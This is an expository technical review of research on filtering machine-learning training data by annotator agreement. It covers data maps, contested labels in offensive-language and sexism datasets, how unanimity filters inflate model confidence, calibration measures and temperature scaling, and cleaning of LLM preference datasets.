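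This is a reason to filter, especially before selecting the hardest part of a dataset. If 2% of all labels are wrong and every error falls in the least confident third, the error rate in that third is 6%. The experiments used far more noise than most cleaned datasets contain, and none tested a filter. Still, a developer who keeps difficult examples to improve performance on unfamiliar data has good reason to correct their labels first.

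### Tests with large language models

Few researchers have tested data maps with LLMs. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 ran similar tests, but each differs from the original experiments in an important way.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, trained LLMs with seven or eight billion parameters on comparisons between responses. Their "variability" measures the spread of quality scores among responses to the same prompt, not change during training. When variability is low, the responses are similarly good or similarly bad, so they are harder to rank. With one model and training method, training on the third of the prompts whose responses were similarly good produced a model that won 25.2% of comparisons on a standard test, against 17.5% for all the data and 4.9% for a random third. Prompts whose responses were similarly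 bad gave only 5.2%, so low variability alone was not enough. With another training method, the selected third did slightly worse than the full data.

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, drew maps of LLM-written data, but trained RoBERTa-large rather than an LLM on the selections. They ran the same tests on human-written data, where high variability brought no general advantage. Models trained on film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews scored 53.0% with the most variable third of the examples, 56.6% with a random third and 57.1% with all the data. The third that the model had most often labelled correctly during training did best, at 58.9%. On a grammar task, the most variable third scored 92.1%, slightly better than a random third at 91.6%. Several models in the study scored at chance after training, so small differences between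 selections may not be reliable.

The synthetic examples were usually easier to learn than human-written ones in the two text-classification tasks. Lago and colleagues tried to change this by showing the LLMs examples from each region of the map and asking explicitly for ambiguous ones. The requests had no consistent effect on variability. A developer whose filter has removed too many unstable examples may therefore be unable to replace them just by asking an LLM for more.

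## Experiments that keep or remove examples by human agreement

The data-map experiments chose training examples by a model's behaviour. A smaller group of studies chose them by how far human annotators agreed, which tests an agreement filter directly. Their results are easy to misread because filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a model may do worse simply because it had fewer examples. And if the test set went through the same filter, it can't measure any loss on contested examples.

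### Filtering and soft labels on five language tasks

Jamison and Gurevych (2015) made the broadest comparison, in *Noise or additional information?*. Their tasks were rating political bias in blog sentences, checking whether a word had the right stem, deciding whether one sentence implies another, tagging parts of speech in tweets, and rating the sadness of headlines. Most items had labels from five or ten annotators. They scored agreement on each item from −1 to 1 and removed training items below a cutoff, but did not filter the test items. They also tried soft labels, repeating each training item with every label it had received and weighting each copy by the votes for its label.

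| Task | Low-agreement test items: no filter, filter, soft labels | High-agreement test items: no filter, filter, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias | 0.144, 0.210, 0.131 | 0.221, 0.222, 0.210 |
| Word stems | 0.568, 0.569, 0.539 | 0.927, 0.924, 0.957 |
| Implication | 0.330, 0.361, 0.304 | 0.831, 0.831, 0.836 |
| Parts of speech | 0.370, 0.382, 0.353 | 0.878, 0.901, 0.880 |
| Sadness | 0.115, 0.265, 0.112 | 0.476, 0.505, 0.477 |

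(The bias and sadness scores are correlations with the average human rating. The others are equivalent to accuracy.)

Removing low-agreement examples from the training data made the models better at low-agreement examples, even though it cut roughly 15% of the bias sentences and 29% of the implication pairs. The improvement was statistically significant for bias, parts of speech and sadness. Soft labels gave no consistent benefit.

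Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The sadness result is based on 20 headlines, and 36% on a yes-or-no implication task is still worse than guessing. When they had several cutoffs to choose from, Jamison and Gurevych also picked the one that worked best on low-agreement items in a separate development set. A stricter cutoff did worse than no filter on all four tasks where they tried it. On political bias, for instance, the overall correlation fell from 0.236 to 0.140. They plausibly blame the lack of training data, but they did not check this by training on random subsets of the same size.

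### How contested examples can hurt on clear ones

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) made an earlier theoretical argument for filtering in *Learning with Annotation Noise*. They assume that annotators label easy items reliably but that their personal biases decide the label on hard ones. An algorithm that minimises its number of mistakes is fairly robust to this noise, but the voted perceptron, which adjusts its decision boundary after each mistake, can misclassify easy items as a result. In the worst case, many hard items with coin-flip labels lie together, far from the correct boundary, and pull the learned boundary away from it.

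*Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014) looked for this effect in real data. Twenty annotators judged whether each of 2,326 words in ten texts was related to an earlier word ("old") or not ("new"). The researchers called a word easy if at most 2 annotators or at least 17 chose "old", very hard if 9 to 11 did, and hard otherwise. They trained a simple classifier on different mixtures of these groups and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

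| Training data | Approximate number of words | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy, plus 100 hard | 1,100 | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Easy and hard | 1,700 | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 1,900 | 76.1% | 65.0% |

Adding all the hard words lowered accuracy on easy words by 1.7 points, even though the training set grew by about 70%. It raised accuracy on hard words by 1.1 points, but that gain means little because about 65% of the hard words leaned towards "new", so a classifier that always answered "new" would have scored about the same.

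The hard word "deck" shows how the damage happened. The classifier relied on two measures of how closely words are related, one from a dictionary-like database and one from newspaper text. In a passage about an observation deck, the database linked "deck" to "buy", because a deck can be a packet of illegal drugs and to buy someone can mean to bribe them. Most annotators saw no connection. Training on words like this made the classifier rely less on the database, so it missed clear relationships that only the database captured, such as the one between "stall" and "market". Language models have far more information about context than these two measures provide, so they may be less prone to this mistake.

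### Equal amounts of data at each level of agreement

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) controlled for the amount of data and tested on contested items separately. Five annotators judged whether each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election or Black Lives Matter was offensive. They were unanimous on 43% of the tweets, split 4–1 on 29% and split 3–2 on 28%. The researchers took 900 training tweets from each group, half of them offensive, used them to fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, and measured performance with F1 scores.

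| Training tweets | Number | Tested on unanimous tweets | Tested on 4–1 tweets | Tested on 3–2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |

When each training set had 900 tweets, training on the 3–2 group gave far worse results on clear tweets and slightly better results on contested ones. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that contested training data is not especially useful for contested tests, because the model in the bottom row did best on 3–2 tweets. But that model had twice as much data. The fairer comparison is 0.567 against 0.552, which is too close to show whether contested training data is especially useful for contested tests.

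No model could do very well on the 3–2 tweets, because their labels are unreliable. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a tweet offensive. Five of them will vote 3–2 for "offensive" 34.6% of the time and 3–2 against it 23.0% of the time. When such tweets get a 3–2 vote, the majority label is therefore "offensive" only 60% of the time, and a model that always gave the more popular answer would be marked wrong on the other 40%.

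Mixing the groups gives the clearest guidance on where to set a filter. Across all the test tweets, the model trained on 900 unanimous tweets scored 0.746. Adding 900 tweets with a 4–1 vote raised this to 0.755, while adding 900 with a 3–2 vote lowered it to 0.723. Using all 2,700 gave 0.745. For this task, a unanimity rule would discard useful tweets, but there is a reasonable case for dropping the 3–2 tweets if the only alternative is to train on their majority labels. The case is weaker for a model that has already trained on a larger collection of abusive tweets, since including the 3–2 tweets then lowered the score only from 0.756 to 0.752.

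The 3–2 labels still contained some information. When the researchers replaced them with random labels, the score of a model trained only on those tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505.

Adding contested tweets did not help on unfamiliar topics either. Models trained on two topics and tested on the third scored 0.732 with unanimous and 4–1 tweets, and 0.722 with the 3–2 tweets added. This is a fairly easy test of generalization, since the tweets on all three topics came from the same website, year and annotation process.

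### What a test set of clear examples conceals

Leonardelli and colleagues also examined OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most systems scored above 0.90 at detecting offensive English tweets. They collected five new labels for each of 1,173 test tweets. The annotators were unanimous on 76% of these tweets and split 3–2 on under 10%. The 81 systems they analysed averaged 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on the 3–2 tweets, so the high scores depended heavily on the test containing few contested tweets.

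In the HateXplain dataset, three annotators labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal", and they disagreed on about half the test posts. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained BERT on the majority labels. The model was 80% accurate on unanimous posts, 58% accurate on the others and 69% accurate overall. A developer who kept only the unanimous test posts would therefore report accuracy 11 points higher for the same model. Neither this study nor the OffensEval analysis compared filtered with unfiltered training data, but both show how much poor performance a filtered test set could hide.

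### Using model stability to decide which contested examples to drop

One compromise uses data maps to drop contested examples unless the model's predictions on them were unstable during training. In *Analyzing Offensive Language Dataset Insights from Training Dynamics and Human Agreement Level*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter, CONELA, on implicit hate speech, which uses hints and coded language. CONELA keeps every unanimous post and the contested posts in the map's high-variability region, but removes contested posts in the easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn regions.

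Comparing annotator agreement with a model's confidence tests whether model behaviour can help separate useful from harmful disagreement. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* found correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between annotator agreement and a model's average confidence in the label across three datasets, including Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets, so the two measures overlap only partly.

Kim and colleagues trained BERT on each of three datasets, from which CONELA removed 20%, 7% and 29% of the posts. They tested each model on five datasets, including two that they never used for training. CONELA beat the full training data in all 15 combinations. On the two datasets used only for testing, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 8.2 points. They also tried other filters on SBIC, a collection of about 35,000 social media posts:

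| Contested posts removed from SBIC | Average F1 on five test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 75.10 |
| Easy-to-learn | 75.13 |
| Hard-to-learn | 77.63 |
| High-variability | 76.01 |
| Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn (CONELA) | 78.41 |
| Easy-to-learn and high-variability | 76.97 |
| Hard-to-learn and high-variability | 75.43 |
| All | 77.41 |

These results support removing at least some contested posts but give much weaker support for keeping the high-variability ones. Removing the high-variability posts lowered the score when the hard-to-learn posts had already been removed, but raised it when the easy-to-learn posts had been removed or when no other posts had. The most direct comparison is between CONELA and removing every contested post, but the scores for the latter are exactly 1.00 point below CONELA's on all five test sets. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce that pattern,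 so those scores are doubtful.

CONELA's gains over the full data can't come from extra examples, because it used fewer. But Kim and colleagues did not include random subsets of the same size, and the filters in the table removed different numbers of posts. Most of the tests used datasets other than the training one, which guards against testing only on examples that resemble the filtered data. But they don't report separate scores for contested test posts, so the whole improvement could have come from clear ones.

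### Tests with large language models

Two recent studies filtered human judgments before training LLMs, and their results seem to conflict. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,761 chatbot responses from 1,095 people, with about three raters per response. They trained seven LLMs to produce less toxic text using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one response over another. A toxicity score fell by 0.242 when they trained on every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they used majority voting, and 0.039 when they kept only responses with complete agreement.

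Ali and colleagues conclude that consensus filtering weakens alignment, but a small training set could explain much of the poor result. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so requiring complete agreement would have left only around 260. They did not compare this with a random selection of 260. They also used an LLM judge to score toxicity and did not report separate results for responses that people would dispute.

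*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) did include random selections of equal size. Its main dataset has 6,920 English and Spanish posts, which six annotators labelled as sexist or not. The researchers used DPO to train OpenAI's GPT-4o to prefer the majority label over the opposite one, then tested it on 692 posts from across the range of annotator agreement.

| Training posts for GPT-4o | Number | F1 |
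|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Half with the highest agreement | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Unanimous posts only | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Posts with a 3–3 vote only | 665 | 0.653 |

Training on 1,661 unanimous posts worked as well as training on everything, but the filter may not be the reason, since a random half of the data did about as well as the half with the highest agreement. Wang and colleagues made five such comparisons, using GPT-4o, two much smaller LLMs (Llama and Qwen), and a second dataset with three annotators per post, and found no significant difference in any of them.

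Training on the 3–3 posts made GPT-4o perform worse than it had before training. A 3–3 vote has no majority, so the label on each of these posts was arbitrary. The size of the training set does not explain the drop, because training on 554 unanimous posts gave a score of 0.800. The result is evidence against forcing a label onto an evenly divided vote, but it does not show whether the posts would be useful with a better training target.

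With only 554 training posts, the filter did some harm. Llama scored 0.512 after training on random unanimous posts and 0.543 after training on random posts of every kind. Selecting posts to preserve the original mix of votes removed the disadvantage. On Qwen the gap was only half a point. The Llama result is also fragile, because the researchers raised the untrained model's score to 0.604 by changing how confident it had to be before it called a post sexist. That score was higher than those of every model trained on 554 posts and the model trained on all the data.

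Wang and colleagues also split GPT-4o's test results by annotator agreement. The fine-tuned versions, except the one trained on 3–3 posts, were 91–94% accurate on the 426 posts where at least five annotators agreed. They were 63–67% accurate on the 266 more contested posts, compared with 61% before fine-tuning. On contested posts, filtered and unfiltered training therefore differed by at most four points, or about 11 posts.

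## How training only on agreed examples makes a model overconfident

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, filtering GPT-4o's training posts by agreement made little difference to the model's accuracy. But accuracy doesn't depend on how confident a model is, so a filter can leave the model's answers unchanged and still make it far too confident about contested examples. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

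### What a unanimity rule does to confidence

Suppose a dataset contains many similar comments, and each evaluator who reads one has a probability $p$ of calling it toxic. Several evaluators vote independently on each comment, and the filter keeps only the unanimous ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of "toxic" labels among the comments that remain is the chance of a unanimous "toxic" vote divided by the chance of any unanimous vote. For $m$ evaluators this is

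$$q = \frac{p^m}{p^m + (1-p)^m}$$

If 70% of evaluators would call a comment toxic, three evaluators will all label it "toxic" 34.3% of the time and all label it "fine" 2.7% of the time. The filter keeps 37 of every 100 such comments, and 93% of those it keeps are labeled "toxic". With five evaluators, that share rises to 99%. A model trained with cross-entropy loss learns to match the share, so it becomes 93% or 99% confident that these comments are toxic, even though 30% of evaluators would call them fine.

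The pattern is simpler in terms of odds. The original odds are 7 to 3, and after a unanimous vote of three they are 343 to 27, which is 7 to 3 cubed. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = m\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the unanimity rule multiplies the log-odds by the number of evaluators. Multiplying by a positive number never moves a probability from one side of 50% to the other. The model's preferred answer stays the same, and so does its accuracy.

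Keeping every comment with its majority label also inflates confidence, but by much less:

| Evaluators who would say "toxic" | Learned from unanimous votes of three | Unanimous votes of five | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 93% | 99% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

The gap is widest for comments that lean moderately one way. With three evaluators and a unanimity rule, it peaks at about 23 percentage points when $p$ is near 70%.

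### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that the model has enough data and flexibility to learn the right share of labels for each kind of comment, and that nothing else in training holds its confidence down. It also assumes that comments the model can't tell apart all have the same $p$. Suppose half of them have a $p$ of 90% and half a $p$ of 50%. The average is still 70%, but the model learns 87% from unanimous votes of three, rather than the 93% the formula gives.

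Correlation between evaluators also weakens the effect. Suppose all the judges copy a single verdict on 39% of comments and vote independently on the rest. The correlation between any two votes is then 0.39, the value taken from Kohli earlier. If the starting figure is 70%, the model learns 78% with three judges and 76% with five. Adding judges lowers the figure because the copied verdicts always pass the filter, while the independent ones pass less often as the panel grows. If the correlation instead arises because $p$ varies smoothly from comment to comment (following a beta distribution), the model learns 81% with three judges and 85% with five. The average correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how much confidence the filter adds.

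Judges that share a bias can make a model overconfident even without the filter. If three LLM judges always call a certain kind of comment toxic, although 30% of people would not, the filter keeps every such comment and so adds nothing to the model's confidence. The model still learns to be certain that these comments are toxic, which makes it badly overconfident relative to human opinion.

The formula is also of little use for examples that rarely survive. With five evaluators and a $p$ of 70%, only about 17 of 100 comments remain, and there is a 78% chance that none of them is labeled "fine". If none is, nothing in that group stops the model's confidence from approaching 100%. Near an even split, about 6% of comments survive, so the model's confidence there depends mostly on how it extrapolates from clearer cases.

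Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, derives the same expression for images that several labellers must agree on. In a simulated example with cats, dogs and seven labellers, the filter empties the region around the boundary between the classes. A model can then draw a very sharp boundary through that region without getting any training examples wrong.

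### Majority labels from larger panels

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022, revised October 2026) analyzes the effect of majority labels in much more detail. In its model, each example has a set of numerical features, and a weighted sum of those features gives the log-odds that a labeler says yes. The labelers all use the same weights but vote independently. The paper compares two logistic regressions. One learns from every individual label, so an example with seven yes votes and three no votes contributes all ten. The other learns only from each example's majority label.

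Given enough examples, the first regression recovers the correct weights. The second finds weights in the right proportions, but all of them are too large, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of labelers. For large panels and normally distributed features, solving the paper's equation gives a factor of about $0.9\sqrt{m}$. With 25 labelers, the log-odds are about 4.5 times too large, so the model assigns a probability of about 98% to "yes" on an example where 70% of labelers would say yes. A unanimity rule would multiply the log-odds by 25, according to the derivation above.

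The square root arises because a large panel of $m$ members almost always produces the same majority unless the probability of a yes is within roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ of one half. As the panel grows, this range narrows, so the model's transition from a confident no to a confident yes becomes steeper.

Majority labels also discard information about where the boundary lies. Quadrupling the number of labelers cuts the variance of the estimated boundary to a quarter if the regression uses every label, but only to about a half if it uses only majority labels. The loss is small on very noisy problems, where the labels on most examples are nearly random and voting helps a lot, and larger on easier problems.

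Using every label works best if the logistic formula correctly describes how labelers behave, but majority labels are more robust if it doesn't. In that case, the regression on individual labels eventually stops gaining precision as labelers are added, while the regression on majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. A large panel's majority is usually on the correct side of the boundary even if the votes don't follow the assumed curve. Developers therefore have a good reason to use majority labels if they can't model the labelers well and only need the model to pick an answer. But the model's confidence will still be too high by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$.

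A developer also cannot recover the right confidence from majority labels alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that different combinations of panel size, labeler behaviour and weights can produce the same majority labels. Someone who receives a dataset without the votes or a record of how the labelers behaved cannot tell which combination produced the labels.

### Experiments with individual and majority labels

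Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak. Each photograph had labels from 39 crowdworkers. The researchers converted the photographs into 25 numerical features, fitted both kinds of regression with 1 to 35 labelers, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Both methods classified the birds better as the number of labelers grew, but using every label gave significantly better accuracy and calibration.

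Their second experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 human labels each. The two methods differed little on the full dataset because labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Individual labels did better when the researchers restricted the test to 441 images on which at most 90% of labelers agreed. So if most cases in a dataset are clear, the choice of method may hardly matter on average, even if it matters a great deal for the contested cases.

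A third experiment used a neural network to simulate the labelers on 60,000 images. Using every label beat majority voting and two methods that estimate each labeler's reliability, including Dawid and Skene's. This test favoured using every label because the researchers generated the labels from the same kind of model that they then fitted.

All three experiments fitted simple regressions to features from existing image networks, and none removed contested examples. The closest evidence for language models comes from *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), which trained RoBERTa-large on about 42,000 posts with majority labels for hate speech. On new posts, the model's confidence was mostly near the top of the scale, whether or not the annotators had agreed and whether or not the model was right. It was only slightly lower on contested posts. Training on soft labels spread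 the confidence out more, but the model was still highly confident about many contested posts. Most posts had only a few annotators, so the soft labels were rough estimates of opinion.

The same algebra should apply to reward models. A common design converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer the first response. That difference is the log-odds of that preference, so a unanimity rule with three independent evaluators would triple it. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Khurana and colleagues tested a reward model.

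### Measuring calibration when people disagree

The usual measure of overconfidence is expected calibration error. It groups a model's predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with an average confidence of 90% and gets 80% right, a gap of 10 points. It makes another 300 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 58% right, a gap of 2 points. Its expected calibration error is (100 × 10 + 300 × 2) / 400, or 4 points.

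Researchers normally count a prediction as right if it matches the majority label, which makes a model that matches divided opinion look underconfident. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, measured this effect on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset with 100 human labels for each pair. A model that gave each label a probability equal to the share of people who chose it would always be scored as right, but its average confidence on these pairs would be only about 75%. Its expected calibration error would therefore be 0.25, which is worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary RoBERTa model.

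ChaosNLI exaggerates the problem because it includes only pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The perfect forecaster would score much better on a dataset of mostly clear examples. But an agreement filter removes examples like those in ChaosNLI, so the usual measure is least reliable on the examples where a developer needs to check the filter's effects.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human votes on each example. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the differences across all labels. If a model gives three labels 90%, 8% and 2%, and people split 60%, 30% and 10%, the differences are 30, 22 and 8 points, so the distance is 30 points. The perfect forecaster scores zero, as it should. They also compare how uncertain the model and the people are, and whether both rank the labels in the same order. RoBERTa chose the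 majority label on 74% of the pairs but got the full ranking right on 62%.

These measures need several votes per example, which most datasets don't have, but even 20 can be a decent guide. Baan and colleagues drew panels of 20 votes from the 100 available, and the panels came far closer to the full distribution than RoBERTa's predictions did.

### Temperature scaling with the wrong target

After training, developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it, without changing its top answer. Developers pick the temperature that best fits a separate set of labelled examples.

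With two possible labels, dividing the scores by a temperature divides the log-odds by the same number. In the ideal derivation above, a temperature of 3 would therefore exactly undo the effect of a unanimity rule with three evaluators, turning 93% back into 70%. But the developer can find that temperature only by fitting it to unfiltered examples with individual evaluators' labels. On examples that passed the same filter, a confidence of 93% is already correct, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves the model's confidence unchanged.

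Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, examine the effect of fitting the temperature to majority labels. They measure calibration first with the usual expected calibration error, scored against majority labels. They then score the model against a label drawn at random from the annotator distribution, and average the result over 100 draws. If 70% of annotators chose the model's answer, it counts as right in about 70 of those draws.

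The first experiment uses an artificial dataset of three clusters of points. Two clusters are unambiguous. In the third, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first. A small network trained on the majority labels was slightly underconfident when measured against those labels, as is usual. Temperature scaling therefore set the temperature to 0.62, which made the network more confident. Its calibration error against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its error against the annotator distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. If the three clusters are equal in size, a network that is certain of the majority label everywhere would be 30 points too confident on a third of the data, or 10 points overall, which is close to the scaled network's error. Two other standard correction methods gave nearly the same result.

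On real annotations, scaling to majority labels did not increase the error against the annotator distribution, but much of that error remained. The table shows the error for two image models on CIFAR-10H and two language models on ChaosNLI.

| Model and dataset | No scaling | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to annotator distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% |
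| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% |
| RoBERTa-large, ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% |

The results differ from the artificial case because these models started out overconfident even by the standard of the majority labels. Temperature scaling reduced their overconfidence, but not enough. For ResNet-50 it produced a temperature of 2.03, while matching the annotators required 3.18. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority labels always make the temperature too low. They found a similar pattern on two sets of skin images, where scaling to majority labels left errors of 17% to 25%. The annotators in those two sets were simulated, so the exact figures mean less.

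A more flexible correction doesn't help if it is still fitted to majority labels. Tao and colleagues tried a method with a full matrix of adjustable parameters instead of one temperature. When they fitted it to majority labels, RoBERTa-large had an error of 11.55%, slightly worse than with simple temperature scaling. Fitting it to the annotator distribution instead reduced the error to 2.57%.

Perhaps the most useful result is that one label per example was enough to fit the temperature, provided it came from a randomly chosen annotator and not from a vote. This gave errors of 1.45% for ResNet-50 and 2.82% for RoBERTa-large, about as good as using every vote. A single random label provides little information about any one example, but over thousands of examples, these labels differ from the model's predictions about as often as people's answers do, while majority labels leave out the minority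 votes.

A single temperature can only fix confidence on average, however, and doesn't identify which examples people disagree about. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, its expected calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, the model made very large errors on fewer examples, but it also matched people almost perfectly on fewer.

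### How a filtered test set hides the damage

An overconfident model can look perfectly calibrated if the test examples pass through the same filter as the training examples. For example, a filter might keep only comments on which three evaluators agree. Among comments that 70% of evaluators would call toxic, 93% of those that remain in the test set are labeled toxic, so a model that gives them a 93% probability of being toxic looks calibrated.

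| Model's confidence in "toxic" | Tested on unanimous comments | Tested on all comments, one random evaluator each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23 points too low | Correct |
| 93% | Correct | 23 points too high |

The filtered test therefore gives a higher score to the model that has learned the wrong share of opinion than to the one that has learned the right share, so a developer who chooses by test score will pick the overconfident model. An unfiltered test would reveal the problem. With 200 comments of this kind and one randomly chosen evaluator for each, the standard error is about 3 points, so a gap of 23 points would be obvious.

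Aitchison makes the same point while explaining a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible versions of a network. These networks often score better when researchers artificially reduce the uncertainty in that average, although in theory this shouldn't help. Aitchison argues that the extra certainty helps because image benchmarks mostly contain pictures whose labels people agreed on. The sharpened probability is the right one to report if the test images were selected in the same way, but not if they come "from the wild" with one labeller each.

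To test this, Aitchison used photographs of galaxies, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained the 12,500 galaxies with the highest agreement, and the other contained 12,500 chosen at random. Each dataset supplied its own training and test images. Artificially reducing uncertainty changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the benefit of reducing uncertainty almost disappeared when the network trained on about 50 human labels per image instead of one.

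Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, separated the effect of filtering the training set from that of filtering the test set. They trained a network to act as a panel of labellers, drew several labels for each image from its probabilities, and kept only the images with unanimous labels. Reducing uncertainty did not improve the test score when they filtered only the training images, but it did when they also removed the contested images from the test set, which fits the calculation in the table. They tried only reductions in uncertainty, so they did not test the other half of the prediction, that more uncertainty would help on the unfiltered test.

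Noci and colleagues also found evidence against Aitchison's explanation. On two image collections, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, reducing uncertainty gave no benefit unless they also trained on altered copies of the images or, for the house numbers, on only a small part of the data. People had curated both collections, but the published descriptions don't say how many labellers saw each image or whether all of them had to agree. The filtering may have been much milder than a unanimity rule, in which case it would have affected confidence less.

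## Removing contested pairs from preference data

Some of the best results for filtering come from preference data. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Developers use these pairs to train reward models, or to train an LLM directly with DPO. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in public datasets may be corrupted. A filter therefore has many doubtful pairs to remove, but the estimates don't show how many are mistakes and how many are pairs on which people disagree.

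### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The most successful method used a committee of six publicly available reward models. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. A label fails if at least four models vote against it under the majority rule, or all six under the unanimous rule. Yeh and Li either removed the pairs whose labels failed or flipped those labels. They then trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each version of the data and used another reward model to score the trained models' responses to test prompts.

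| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority rule, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority rule, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous rule, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous rule, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removal by majority had the highest score of any method on all four datasets. Across eight preference-training algorithms and the four datasets, it beat no cleaning in 30 of 32 comparisons. With four other base models, it won all eight comparisons on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but only three of eight on the other two datasets. These results are good evidence for cleaning Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both contain many pairs about harmful requests.

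Part of the gain from the majority rule may have little to do with labels. Another of the 13 methods ignores the labels and keeps only the 6,000 prompts to which a model assigns the most descriptive tags, a proxy for complexity. On Anthropic-HH, this method used less than 4% of the data and raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72, more than half the gain from the majority rule. Yeh and Li don't report how many pairs the committee removed, and they didn't compare its filtering with removing the same number at random.

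The scores also depend on which answers a reward model rates highly. If the committee rates the same kinds of answers highly, a model trained on the committee's choices will score well whether or not people prefer its answers. Yeh and Li chose the committee from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on that leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. Scores from two more reward models also showed a benefit from majority removal in seven of eight comparisons, but those models may favor the same kinds of answers.

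GPT-4o judged the model trained on majority-filtered data as good as or better than the original in 65% to 77% of cases, using 200 test prompts per dataset. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models would also score above 50%.

### What a majority of six removes

A pair that splits the committee 3–3 stays in the dataset, so the majority rule mainly removes labels that the committee contradicts. If the six models vote independently, the share of pairs removed depends on how likely each model is to reject the label:

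| Kind of pair | Chance that each model rejects the label | Removed by majority rule | Removed by unanimous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 20% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Models evenly divided | 50% | 34% | 1.6% |
| Wrong label | 80% | 90% | 26% |

The majority rule keeps about two-thirds of the pairs on which the models are evenly divided. PrefCleanBench is therefore a more direct test of removing probable label errors than of removing contested pairs.

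When people disagree about a pair, the models may still all prefer the same answer. Suppose people are evenly split between a long answer and a short one, and all six models prefer the long one. With one annotator per pair, about half the labels will favour the short answer, and the filter will remove those. The remaining labels all favour the long answer, so a model trained on them learns a unanimous preference that people don't have.

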